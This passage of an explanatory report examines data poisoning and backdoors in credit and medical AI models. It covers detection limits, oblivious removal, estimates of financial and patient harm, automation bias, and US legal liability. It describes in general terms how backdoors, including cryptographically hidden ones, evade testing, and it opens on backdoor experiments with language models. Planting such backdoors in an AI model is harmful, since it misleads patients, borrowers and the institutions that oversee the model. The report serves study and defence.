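Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

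The result is useful to investigators who already have examples of the attack. It is much less useful to a hospital with no reason to suspect one, because the defender needs inputs correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule but doesn't address how anyone would notice the backdoor. It also excludes attackers who use their secret to craft the training inputs themselves. A clerk's backdoor may therefore lack cryptographic protection and still pass every test the hospital runs.

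### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reply that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

A user can avoid querying a model on an input that an attacker may have corrupted by working out the answer from other inputs. Suppose the correct dose of a drug rises in a straight line with weight, and a backdoor affects the model's output for one 80 kg patient. The hospital could get the doses for two randomly chosen weights instead. If the model gives 30 mg for 60 kg and 35 mg for 70 kg, extending the line gives 40 mg for 80 kg. The hospital would repeat this with other random pairs and take the median, so a few corrupted outputs would not affect the result.

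This is more robust than averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the patient's details, a defence the 2022 work had also considered. An attacker can corrupt all the answers close to a chosen patient, but cannot corrupt answers across the whole range without making the model visibly inaccurate.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- The model is accurate on average. The defender can check this on a random sample, but only with true outcomes for that sample. A lender that knows only what happened to its accepted customers does not have them.
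- The true outcomes are close to a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a straight line, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has a general test for which patterns are suitable.
- The attacker controls the model but not the population or its true outcomes.

The results for straight lines and polynomials also assume that cases are spread evenly across the possible inputs, which is rarely true of patients or borrowers.

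The accuracy requirement can also be severe. In the basic method for straight lines, the model's answers to most questions must be 20 × n times as precise as the corrected answer, where n is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs, guaranteeing a corrected dose within 10 mg would require a model that is usually within 0.05 mg. The clean LASSO model in Müller and colleagues' experiments was off by an average of 8.49 mg a week. A second method requires less accuracy if the variation in the true outcomes is harmless random noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and no hospital could apply them directly to a complex image model.

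### Privacy law and audits across hospitals

One hospital may have too few cases to notice a fault that would be obvious across several. Suppose the 30 cancers in the affected group are spread evenly over ten hospitals that use the same poisoned model. Each hospital has three, and the model misses about one. A sound model would also miss at least one of three cancers 27% of the time, so no hospital would have much reason for concern. If the ten combined their records, they would see 12 misses out of 30.

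Privacy laws such as the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) make it harder to combine those records. HIPAA lets hospitals use patient data for their own operations and for research, but it can require ethics approval, removal of identifying details and formal data-use agreements. Abtahi says most institutions avoid large-scale searches for unusual patterns in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

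The GDPR gives health data special protection. Abtahi reads it as requiring explicit consent for automated analysis that has legal or other significant effects on people, but allowing some processing for legitimate security purposes. A hospital looking for coordinated false records would need a formal monitoring plan and a documented reason for it, and would have to avoid discriminating against the patients it flagged. Abtahi calls these requirements "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

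Some hospitals protect privacy through federated learning, in which each trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to it. This also prevents them from inspecting each other's data. In one of Abtahi's examples, 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 samples, and 250 of one hospital's samples are poisoned. The poisoned samples make up 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the total. The best place to look for them is therefore in that hospital's own records, which the other 49 can't inspect.

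Abtahi expects similar difficulties in the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme to connect health data across 27 countries. He also sees a possible benefit, because a model that disagreed with the others in only one country could provide an early warning. Hospitals might get some of the same benefit by sharing counts of total and missed cancers for each group instead of patient records, although very small counts can identify people.

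### How long detection might take

Abtahi estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, based on expert judgement rather than known attacks. He estimates 3 to 6 months for a poisoned scheduling system and 3 to 5 years for one that allocates donor organs. Elsewhere, he gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that have passed validation. His summary of findings lists the 6 to 12 month estimate alongside experimental results, so readers could mistake it for a measurement.

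The screening example gives a rough check on the estimate. Suppose the programme screens its 50,000 people in a year, and the hospital investigates once the extra misses reach three standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, the extra misses grow with the square root of time. They would reach that threshold in about four months if the hospital tracks the affected group, but in about three years if it tracks only overall sensitivity.

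Both figures assume that the hospital learns of each missed cancer immediately. But it might have to wait until the patient develops symptoms, and some patients would go to another hospital. Six to 12 months is therefore plausible for a hospital that monitors the right group and has good follow-up, but optimistic for one that monitors only the average.

A lender that counts a loan as bad once a payment is 90 days overdue could start to find wrongly approved borrowers within several months. But it will not find wrongly refused applicants, however long it waits, unless it learns how they repaid loans from other lenders.

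## How model errors become financial loss and patient harm

A poisoned credit model can cost a lender money by approving bad loans and by rejecting applicants who would have repaid. The lender's default records include only the losses from bad loans.

Consider a lender that approves 60,000 loans of $10,000 in a year. Its model puts every borrower's chance of default at 4%, but for 600 of them the true figure is 30%, because an attacker's false records made people like them look safe. The lender loses 60% of the debt on each default:

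extra expected loss = 600 × (0.30 − 0.04) × 0.6 × $10,000 = $936,000

That loss comes from 156 extra defaults. The lender already expected 2,400, so its overall default rate rises from 4% to 4.26%, which staff could easily attribute to a weaker economy. Anyone who looked at the 600 borrowers separately would see 180 defaults instead of the expected 24.

The same model also rejects 2,000 applicants who would have been good customers, and the lender would have earned $800 on each. If each applicant instead borrows $10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate 12 percentage points higher, they each pay about $1,200 more in the first year, or a little less if they pay down the debt during the year.

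| Mistake | Who pays | Cost | Visible in default records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 risky loans approved | Lender | $936,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 sound loans refused | Lender | $1.6 million | No |
| 2,000 sound loans refused | Applicants | About $2.4 million | No |

The default records therefore show less than a fifth of the $4.9 million total. Even in profit alone, the lender loses more from the refusals than from the bad loans if it earns more than $468 on an ordinary loan.

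The total mixes different kinds of loss. Applicants lose all of the $2.4 million, but some of it becomes extra profit for the lenders that charged the higher rates, so the economy as a whole loses less. The figures also leave out some harm to borrowers. The people behind the 156 extra defaults took on debts they could not repay and now have damaged credit records. An electrician who cannot borrow to replace her van may lose work worth far more than $1,200.

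### What a missed cancer costs

In the screening programme described earlier, poisoning caused nine extra missed cancers a year among 50,000 people. If 20 programmes of that size use the same model, and nobody finds the fault for 18 months, the total is:

9 × 20 × 1.5 = 270 extra missed cancers

This assumes that no doctor corrects the model. The 270 would be hard to pick out because screening misses many cancers even without an attack. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* covers 901,133 screening examinations in the Netherlands between 1999 and 2019. Of the 7,129 women with breast cancer, about 1,340 had a tumour that an earlier screen had missed. A later round of screening found roughly three-quarters of these tumours, and the rest were found between rounds.

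If the 270 followed the same pattern, the next round would find about 200 of them. That is probably optimistic if the same poisoned model reads the next scan, because it may well repeat the mistake.

The harm from a delay depends on the type of cancer. Three reviews by Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues (2025) combined studies of patients who started treatment late: *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* and *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival*. The table gives the increase in the hazard of death from any cause (roughly, the risk of dying at any given moment).

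| Delay in treatment | Breast cancer | Colorectal cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12% | 14% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 25% | 29% | 1% |
| 12 weeks | 39% | 47% | 1% |

For deaths from breast cancer alone, Ungvari and colleagues found that a 12-week delay raised the hazard by 71%, with a plausible range of 18% to 149%. To get a sense of scale, imagine that 10% of the women with missed tumours would have died of breast cancer within ten years even with prompt treatment. A hazard 71% higher raises that share to:

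1 − 0.9^1.71 ≈ 16.5%

Among 270 women, that means about 18 extra deaths. The two ends of the range give 5 and 35.

The true number could be outside that range. These studies measured the wait between diagnosis and treatment, whereas a tumour missed on a scan delays the diagnosis itself, often by a year or more, which could do more harm. The harm could also be smaller, because tumours found by screening are often at an early stage, and some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Patients who start treatment late may also differ from other patients in ways that affect their survival.

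The lung cancer result does not show that missing a lung tumour is harmless. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can hide the effect of waiting, and a tumour missed on a scan may go untreated for much longer than 12 weeks.

### The cost of false alarms

Poisoning can also make a model classify healthy people as ill. If specificity in the 20 programmes fell from 95% to 94%, they would produce about 14,900 extra false alarms in 18 months.

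Most false alarms end with an all-clear after more scans or a biopsy. About 65,000 women a year in England have a false alarm from breast screening, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*, and some of the resulting anxiety may remain three years later.

Some women also stop attending screening after a false alarm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women came back after a correct all-clear, 67% after a false alarm that led to a recommended biopsy, and 61% after one that led to an early repeat check. Other research found a much smaller effect, a relative fall in attendance of about 3%.

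If the false alarms reduced attendance by 10 percentage points among the 14,900, about 1,490 fewer people would return for the next round. At six cancers per 1,000 people, a rough estimate is that nine cancers would go undetected in that round. With the smaller effect, the number would be about two. The main harms of the false alarms are therefore likely to be anxiety, unnecessary biopsies and wasted staff time.

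### The QRISK2 error

An accidental error in English general practice software shows how wrong data can affect treatment. QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Family doctors (GPs) use it to help decide who should be offered statins, which lower cholesterol. The company TPP had built the calculator into its medical records system, SystmOne.

Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) explains that TPP left some clinical codes out of the QRISK2 calculator. TPP then made more mistakes when translating QRISK2's codes into the different set used by SystmOne. The formula was sound, but it received the wrong medical history for some patients.

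According to NHS England's letter to GPs, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, the fault affected scores based on details that the software filled in from a patient's record, and scores it used to search for people at high risk. Scores were unaffected if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details by hand. Scores dating back to 2009 might have been wrong.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, learned of them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. By 9 June, the MHRA (2016) had confirmed that the problem was fixed and that scores could have been too high or too low.

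TPP put the number of patients affected at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The BMJ's *Computer error may have led to incorrect prescribing of statins* (2016) reported that doctors might have wrongly started or stopped statins for thousands of patients. The MHRA described the overall risk as low, and TPP said most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment.

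These accounts are compatible because an error mattered mainly when it moved someone across a treatment threshold. By 2016, national guidance recommended statins for people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes had not worked. A patient who scored 8% instead of 12% could therefore miss out on treatment, while scoring 5% instead of 3% made no difference. None of these sources gives the number of heart attacks or strokes the errors caused, and TPP had an interest in keeping its estimate of the harm low.

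TPP replaced the faulty code translations, and its system calculated new scores. TPP also gave practices lists of patients to review, divided into four groups. The first priority was patients not on statins whose score had changed from below 20% to 20% or higher.

A patient who had started statins because of an inflated score might now score below 10%, but the drug would have lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without it. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this and let the patient choose whether to stay on statins or try stopping them.

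### Would a doctor or loan officer notice?

GPs used the faulty calculator for up to seven years before its supplier identified the problem. This is some evidence against a common objection to these harm estimates, that a model only advises and a trained person would catch its mistakes. But most of the calculator's errors were small, so we can infer little from it about whether doctors would catch a large one.

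Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
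|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If doctors caught the screening model's extra misses at the rates in the last column, about 150 to 220 of the 270 would remain. This is only a rough guide, because the radiologists rated mammograms on a scale of suspicion and knew they were in a study.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm, but when a poisoned model wrongly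 labels a scan clear, the doctor has to search the whole image.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, found that incorrect AI recommendations worsened diagnostic reasoning even among doctors trained in AI. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

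Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases may have been about 28 points. Doctors being misled explains only part of that drop. The comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap may reflect help that the other doctors did not get.

Wrong advice was common in these experiments, but a model with targeted poisoning would be right most of the time, as the model was in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In that trial, readers diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI, and 120 of the 5,264 predictions they saw were wrong. The AI's help corrected 477 diagnoses that readers had got wrong on their own, and its errors turned 12 correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

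This is good evidence for using an accurate model, but weaker evidence that people would catch a poisoned one. The readers' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 cases. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, which suggests that the model mostly failed on difficult cases. The readers had therefore been right on their own in at most 39 cases, and they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of these, or at least 31%. Poisoning could make a model fail on cases that doctors normally get right, which would put many more correct diagnoses at risk.

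The balance of benefit and harm was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. The change corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the experts' estimates less accurate.

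*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. When they did adjust recommendations with large errors, they tended to make smaller changes.

Loan officers may be more sceptical than doctors, but this doesn't necessarily protect applicants. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had none.

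Participants followed both models only weakly, choosing an applicant the model rated clearly higher only about 55% of the time. The biased model still shifted their choices against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Bank staff would not get this warning about a poisoned model.

### When human review helps

Human review can catch mistakes, particularly when reviewers have information that the model lacks. *Second Opinions* uses data from Lending Club, which randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, verification led to higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict who would default. A similar check might find some of the 600 risky borrowers in the lending example. It would not help the 2,000 sound applicants unless the lender also reviewed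 refusals.

Showing reviewers the model's reasons can help those applicants. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan evaluators. Those who could see the main factors behind a recommendation did not overrule it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving many more bad risks, though too much disagreement made decisions worse.

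Lu's evaluators did best when they noticed that the model's reasons contradicted each other, but a poisoned model's reasons may be consistent. Its explanation for the electrician could list self-employment as a sign of high risk, because its false training records show that pattern. To catch the error, an evaluator would need to know from another source that self-employed customers usually repay.

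Some methods that help people make better decisions with a sound model could make a poisoned model more dangerous. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 150 loan specialists. Some saw the model's exact risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below 50%. Decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with the simpler display than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI.

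In that experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so they generally did best by following it. If the model is poisoned, a display that encourages people to follow it will lead them to repeat more of its errors. The display also hides how close a case was to the decision threshold.

Warnings about individual answers are more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, again put deliberate errors into half of the AI's recommendations. Some doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each answer, based on scores from three other language models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' scores. Such a rating could expose a false claim planted in one company's model, but would be less useful if all the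 models had learned the claim from the same web pages.

A hospital could instead hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then became more likely to miss patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The hospital must also know which predictions to distrust, and a poisoned model may assign high confidence to wrong ones.

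Human review helps only if a person sees the case. The model estimates a 4% default risk for the 600 risky borrowers, so a lender whose staff check only uncertain applications would approve them without review.

### Shared vendors and repeated refusals

A mistake by one supplier can affect many organisations at once, as it did with QRISK2. If each of the 50 to 200 institutions in Abtahi's vendor scenario ran a screening programme like the one above, there would be 675 to 2,700 extra misses over 18 months. Many institutions would have smaller programmes, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

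Sharing a supplier also means that one repair can reach every customer. TPP could recalculate scores for all the practices it supplied, which would have been much harder if each practice had used its own software.

If lenders share a model, an applicant refused by one could be unable to find credit elsewhere. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If they use the same model with the same cutoff, all five refuse the same one in ten.

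Real lenders fall between these extremes. Even lenders with different models often use the same credit bureau data. The $2.4 million estimate assumed that all 2,000 refused applicants could borrow elsewhere. That assumption becomes less realistic the more closely other lenders' models resemble the poisoned one.

The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics, whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. Some 42 models were each used by more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of those companies was also rejected by the others that used the same model.

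Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Every applicant would have passed at least one of the vendor's models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job.

Shared models may not have caused all the repeated rejections. Different models used much of the same data about each applicant, and some people may have kept applying for jobs that suited them badly. Bommasani and colleagues compared the pattern with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

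Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decisions can become worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each of them used before. This can happen without an attack or any other shock.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. That doubt is reasonable for a sound model, since a more accurate model may wrongly reject fewer people, but it is harder to defend for a poisoned one. If five lenders share a poisoned model that rejects all self-employed applicants, a self-employed person turned down by one lender will also be turned down by the other four.

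### Retraining on the model's own decisions

Whether retraining corrects an error depends partly on how the lender acted on it. In the earlier example, false records raised the estimated default risk of self-employed borrowers from 4% to 12%. Two lenders might have the same 1,000 records, 120 of which show defaults. One refuses applicants with an estimated risk above 13%, and the other refuses those above 10%.

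The first lender keeps lending to the self-employed. If it makes 1,000 such loans a year and 4% default, it will have 160 defaults among 2,000 records after the first year, so its estimate falls to 8%. After the second year, the estimate falls to 6.7%. The second lender makes no such loans and gets no new records, so its estimate stays at 12% however often it retrains.

The same reasoning applies to the two groups in the lending example. Once the 600 risky borrowers start to default, the new data will raise the model's estimate of their risk towards 30%. Retraining may therefore fix the $936,000 mistake but leave the costlier refusals in place.

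Data from other lenders could help, but they could also make the error look correct. A refused applicant who borrows elsewhere at a rate 12 percentage points higher has larger monthly payments and is more likely to fall behind. If some of these borrowers default for that reason, the credit bureaus will record the defaults, and the first lender may later train its model on them as evidence that the refusals were right.

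Zeng and colleagues warn that errors can also grow as one automated step triggers another. For example, a credit score might lead to an approval, which might then change the bank's risk limits, with few chances for anyone to intervene. Their argument is based on how financial systems are built and does not establish how often such chains occur or how much they cost.

In medicine, a poisoned model's errors can feed back into training through doctors' readings. Suppose 100 people in the affected group have cancer, the model labels 40 of them healthy, and doctors correct 10 of those mistakes. If the hospital trains its next model on the doctors' final readings, 30 of the 100 cancers will be labelled healthy in the new training data. Deleting the attacker's original records would not remove these labels, because hospital staff created them. Biopsy results or a cancer registry could correct most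 of them, but only after the missed cancers were diagnosed.

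## Who is legally responsible

A lender or hospital whose model someone has poisoned is also a victim, and its obvious defence is that a third party corrupted the data. How well this defence works depends mostly on the kind of claim. The attacker's role matters a great deal if the claim is about carelessness, but much less if it is about an inaccurate letter or an unsafe product.

No court in the US or the EU appears to have ruled on the poisoning of a credit or diagnostic model. The closest rulings concern stolen payroll data, late diagnoses and wrong credit reports, so saying who is legally responsible partly means predicting how far judges would extend those rulings.

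### The defence under US negligence law

In the US, negligence is mostly a matter of state law. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care, and someone else's crime does not automatically remove it. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole data on about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees sued, and the group argued that it had no duty to protect them from criminals. The state's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the group had allegedly created the risk by collecting the data and storing it without adequate security. A patient could make the same argument about a hospital that let too many people edit its training data.

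Borrowers have a harder time winning negligence claims. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty under negligence law to handle a homeowner's request for easier mortgage terms with care. His loss was purely financial, and many states restrict negligence claims for such losses. States differ, though, since the court in *Dittman* allowed a negligence claim for financial losses. In California, the electrician would probably lose a negligence claim before the court considered who had falsified the records.

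Breach depends on what precautions were reasonable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a slightly adapted form, leaving out a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a hospital could check its screening model's results by group for $40,000 a year. Suppose also that an attack would cause nine extra missed cancers, and a court would value each one at $500,000, or $4.5 million in total. If the check cut the yearly chance of this harm from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $45,000 of expected harm a year, and skipping it would be careless. If it cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent only $22,500 a year, and skipping it would be reasonable.

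Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows what the two sides would dispute. Nobody knows the probability of an attack. The patient could cite NIST's warnings about poisoning to argue that the hospital should have foreseen an attack, and the hospital could cite NIST's view that poisoning is difficult in practice. The patient's better argument may be that the same check also catches honest errors, which are far more common.

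The hospital would argue that the attacker's crime was a "superseding cause", an event so independent that it breaks the link between the hospital's carelessness and the harm. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its section 449, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. So once a patient has proved that the hospital should have guarded against poisoning, blaming the attacker would do little to help the hospital's defense.

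The defence is much stronger if no reasonable precaution would have worked. If a supplier deceived a bank with one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, the bank could argue that even careful testing would have found nothing. But it would win mainly because it had not been careless, rather than because a criminal was involved.

The attacker's share of the fault can still affect how much a claimant receives. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the hospital and 70% to an insider who has vanished. The hospital owes $300,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. In a state that makes the hospital liable for the whole sum, it owes $1 million and can try to recover $700,000 from the insider. States also differ on whether juries may divide fault between a careless defendant and a deliberate wrongdoer.

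### Reasons for refusing a loan

Refused borrowers in the US have other rights that they can enforce without proving negligence. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

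The official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, however complicated its model is. If self-employment was a main reason the lender refused the electrician, it has to tell her so.

This duty concerns the factors in the decision, and a lender can meet it even if the model is wrong about them. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and a reason can be valid even if she cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A letter that truthfully names self-employment would therefore probably comply, even though the model counted it so heavily only because of false records.

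The lender faces greater legal risk if its explanation software identifies the wrong factors behind a refusal. False labels distorted such explanations in the stroke experiment described earlier. If the same happened at a bank, thousands of refusal letters could contain false reasons.

Regulation B might protect a lender that sends applicants faulty notices because of data poisoning. A lender is not liable for a faulty notice if the fault was an "inadvertent error", meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The lender could argue that poisoned explanations are an electronic error. An applicant could reply that the software worked as built and that the lender chose an unreliable method. Either way, the lender needs to show that it had tested its explanations, so blaming an outsider would not be enough. It must also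 correct the error as soon as possible after finding it.

### Mistakes in credit reports

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" about the person a report describes. Firms that supply data to bureaus must not report information they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is wrong. When someone disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and the supplier must investigate too.

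These accuracy rules don't help the electrician much, because her own file is correct. Borrowers whose files contain false defaults could have FCRA claims if those entries are in a bureau's records. If the attacker changed only the lender's private copy of the data, nobody's credit report is wrong, and probably nobody has a claim under these rules.

A borrower with a false entry in their credit report may still lose a case against the credit bureau. In *Sarver v. Experian* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that a bureau could generally rely on information from a lender unless it had notice that the lender's data were widely unreliable. A bureau deceived by a poisoner could use this argument at first, but the argument weakens as borrowers file disputes, because 80 complaints about the same lender are a good reason to suspect its data.

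The Supreme Court created another obstacle in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people in the case as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages in federal court over the inaccurate reports. A borrower may therefore be unable to sue over a false record of default that no lender has seen, even if a model developer has already trained on an anonymous copy of it.

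If the lender relied on the electrician's credit report when it refused her, it must tell her which bureau supplied the report. She then has the right to a free copy, which she can check for errors. If she finds none, she can rule out the most common explanation for a surprising refusal, but she still will not have proved that anyone poisoned the model.

### Discrimination claims after July 2026

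ECOA bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and from penalising people for receiving public assistance or using their consumer credit rights. Self-employment is not on the list, so the electrician has a discrimination claim only if the poisoned model also disadvantages a protected group.

Until 21 July 2026, Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and it requires intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The CFPB's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the regulation.

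Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and a sound model approves 80% of each group. An attacker then makes the model refuse all care workers, who are 200 of the women and 20 of the men. If care workers were previously approved at the same rate as everyone else, the approval rate falls to 64% for women and 78.4% for men.

Under a disparate-impact test, a court would ask whether the model caused the gap, whether it served a legitimate business need, and whether the lender could have met that need in a less discriminatory way. The lender would struggle to defend the poisoned model on the last two points, because the model's refusals do not reflect real risk, and a model trained on correct data would treat women better and earn the lender more. The applicants would not have to show that anyone meant to harm women.

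A disparate-treatment claim is much harder, because the lender did not intend to harm women, even if the attacker did. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. It does not specify whose intention counts. If the lender's data analyst poisoned the data, applicants could argue that an employee designed the proxy and that the employer is responsible for it. That argument is weaker if an outsider poisoned the data.

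A lender that keeps using the model after discovering the problem is in a worse legal position, though knowing about the problem is not the same as intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about government jobs, the Supreme Court distinguished between choosing a policy because of its effect on women and choosing it in spite of that effect. A lender could similarly argue that it kept the model for its profits, in spite of the problem.

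Before the CFPB adopted the rule, opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the lending decision. The agency replied that the ban on proxies remains, that disparate-impact liability might discourage AI models that widen access to credit, and that Congress had chosen to limit liability. This reply deals poorly with data poisoning, which can make a model both discriminatory and wrong about risk without the lender intending either.

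### The dispute over what Congress meant

The CFPB bases its legal argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, largely because that law covers actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to results. ECOA only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to motive.

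Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this provision could just distinguish between degrees of intent.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have accepted such claims, with little analysis of the statute's text, and two others that have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

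Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed one in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the other lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

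In the meantime, a refused applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA itself and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. But the Act protects lenders that comply in good faith with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could therefore escape liability for decisions it makes now, however the two cases are decided.

### What remains under housing and state law

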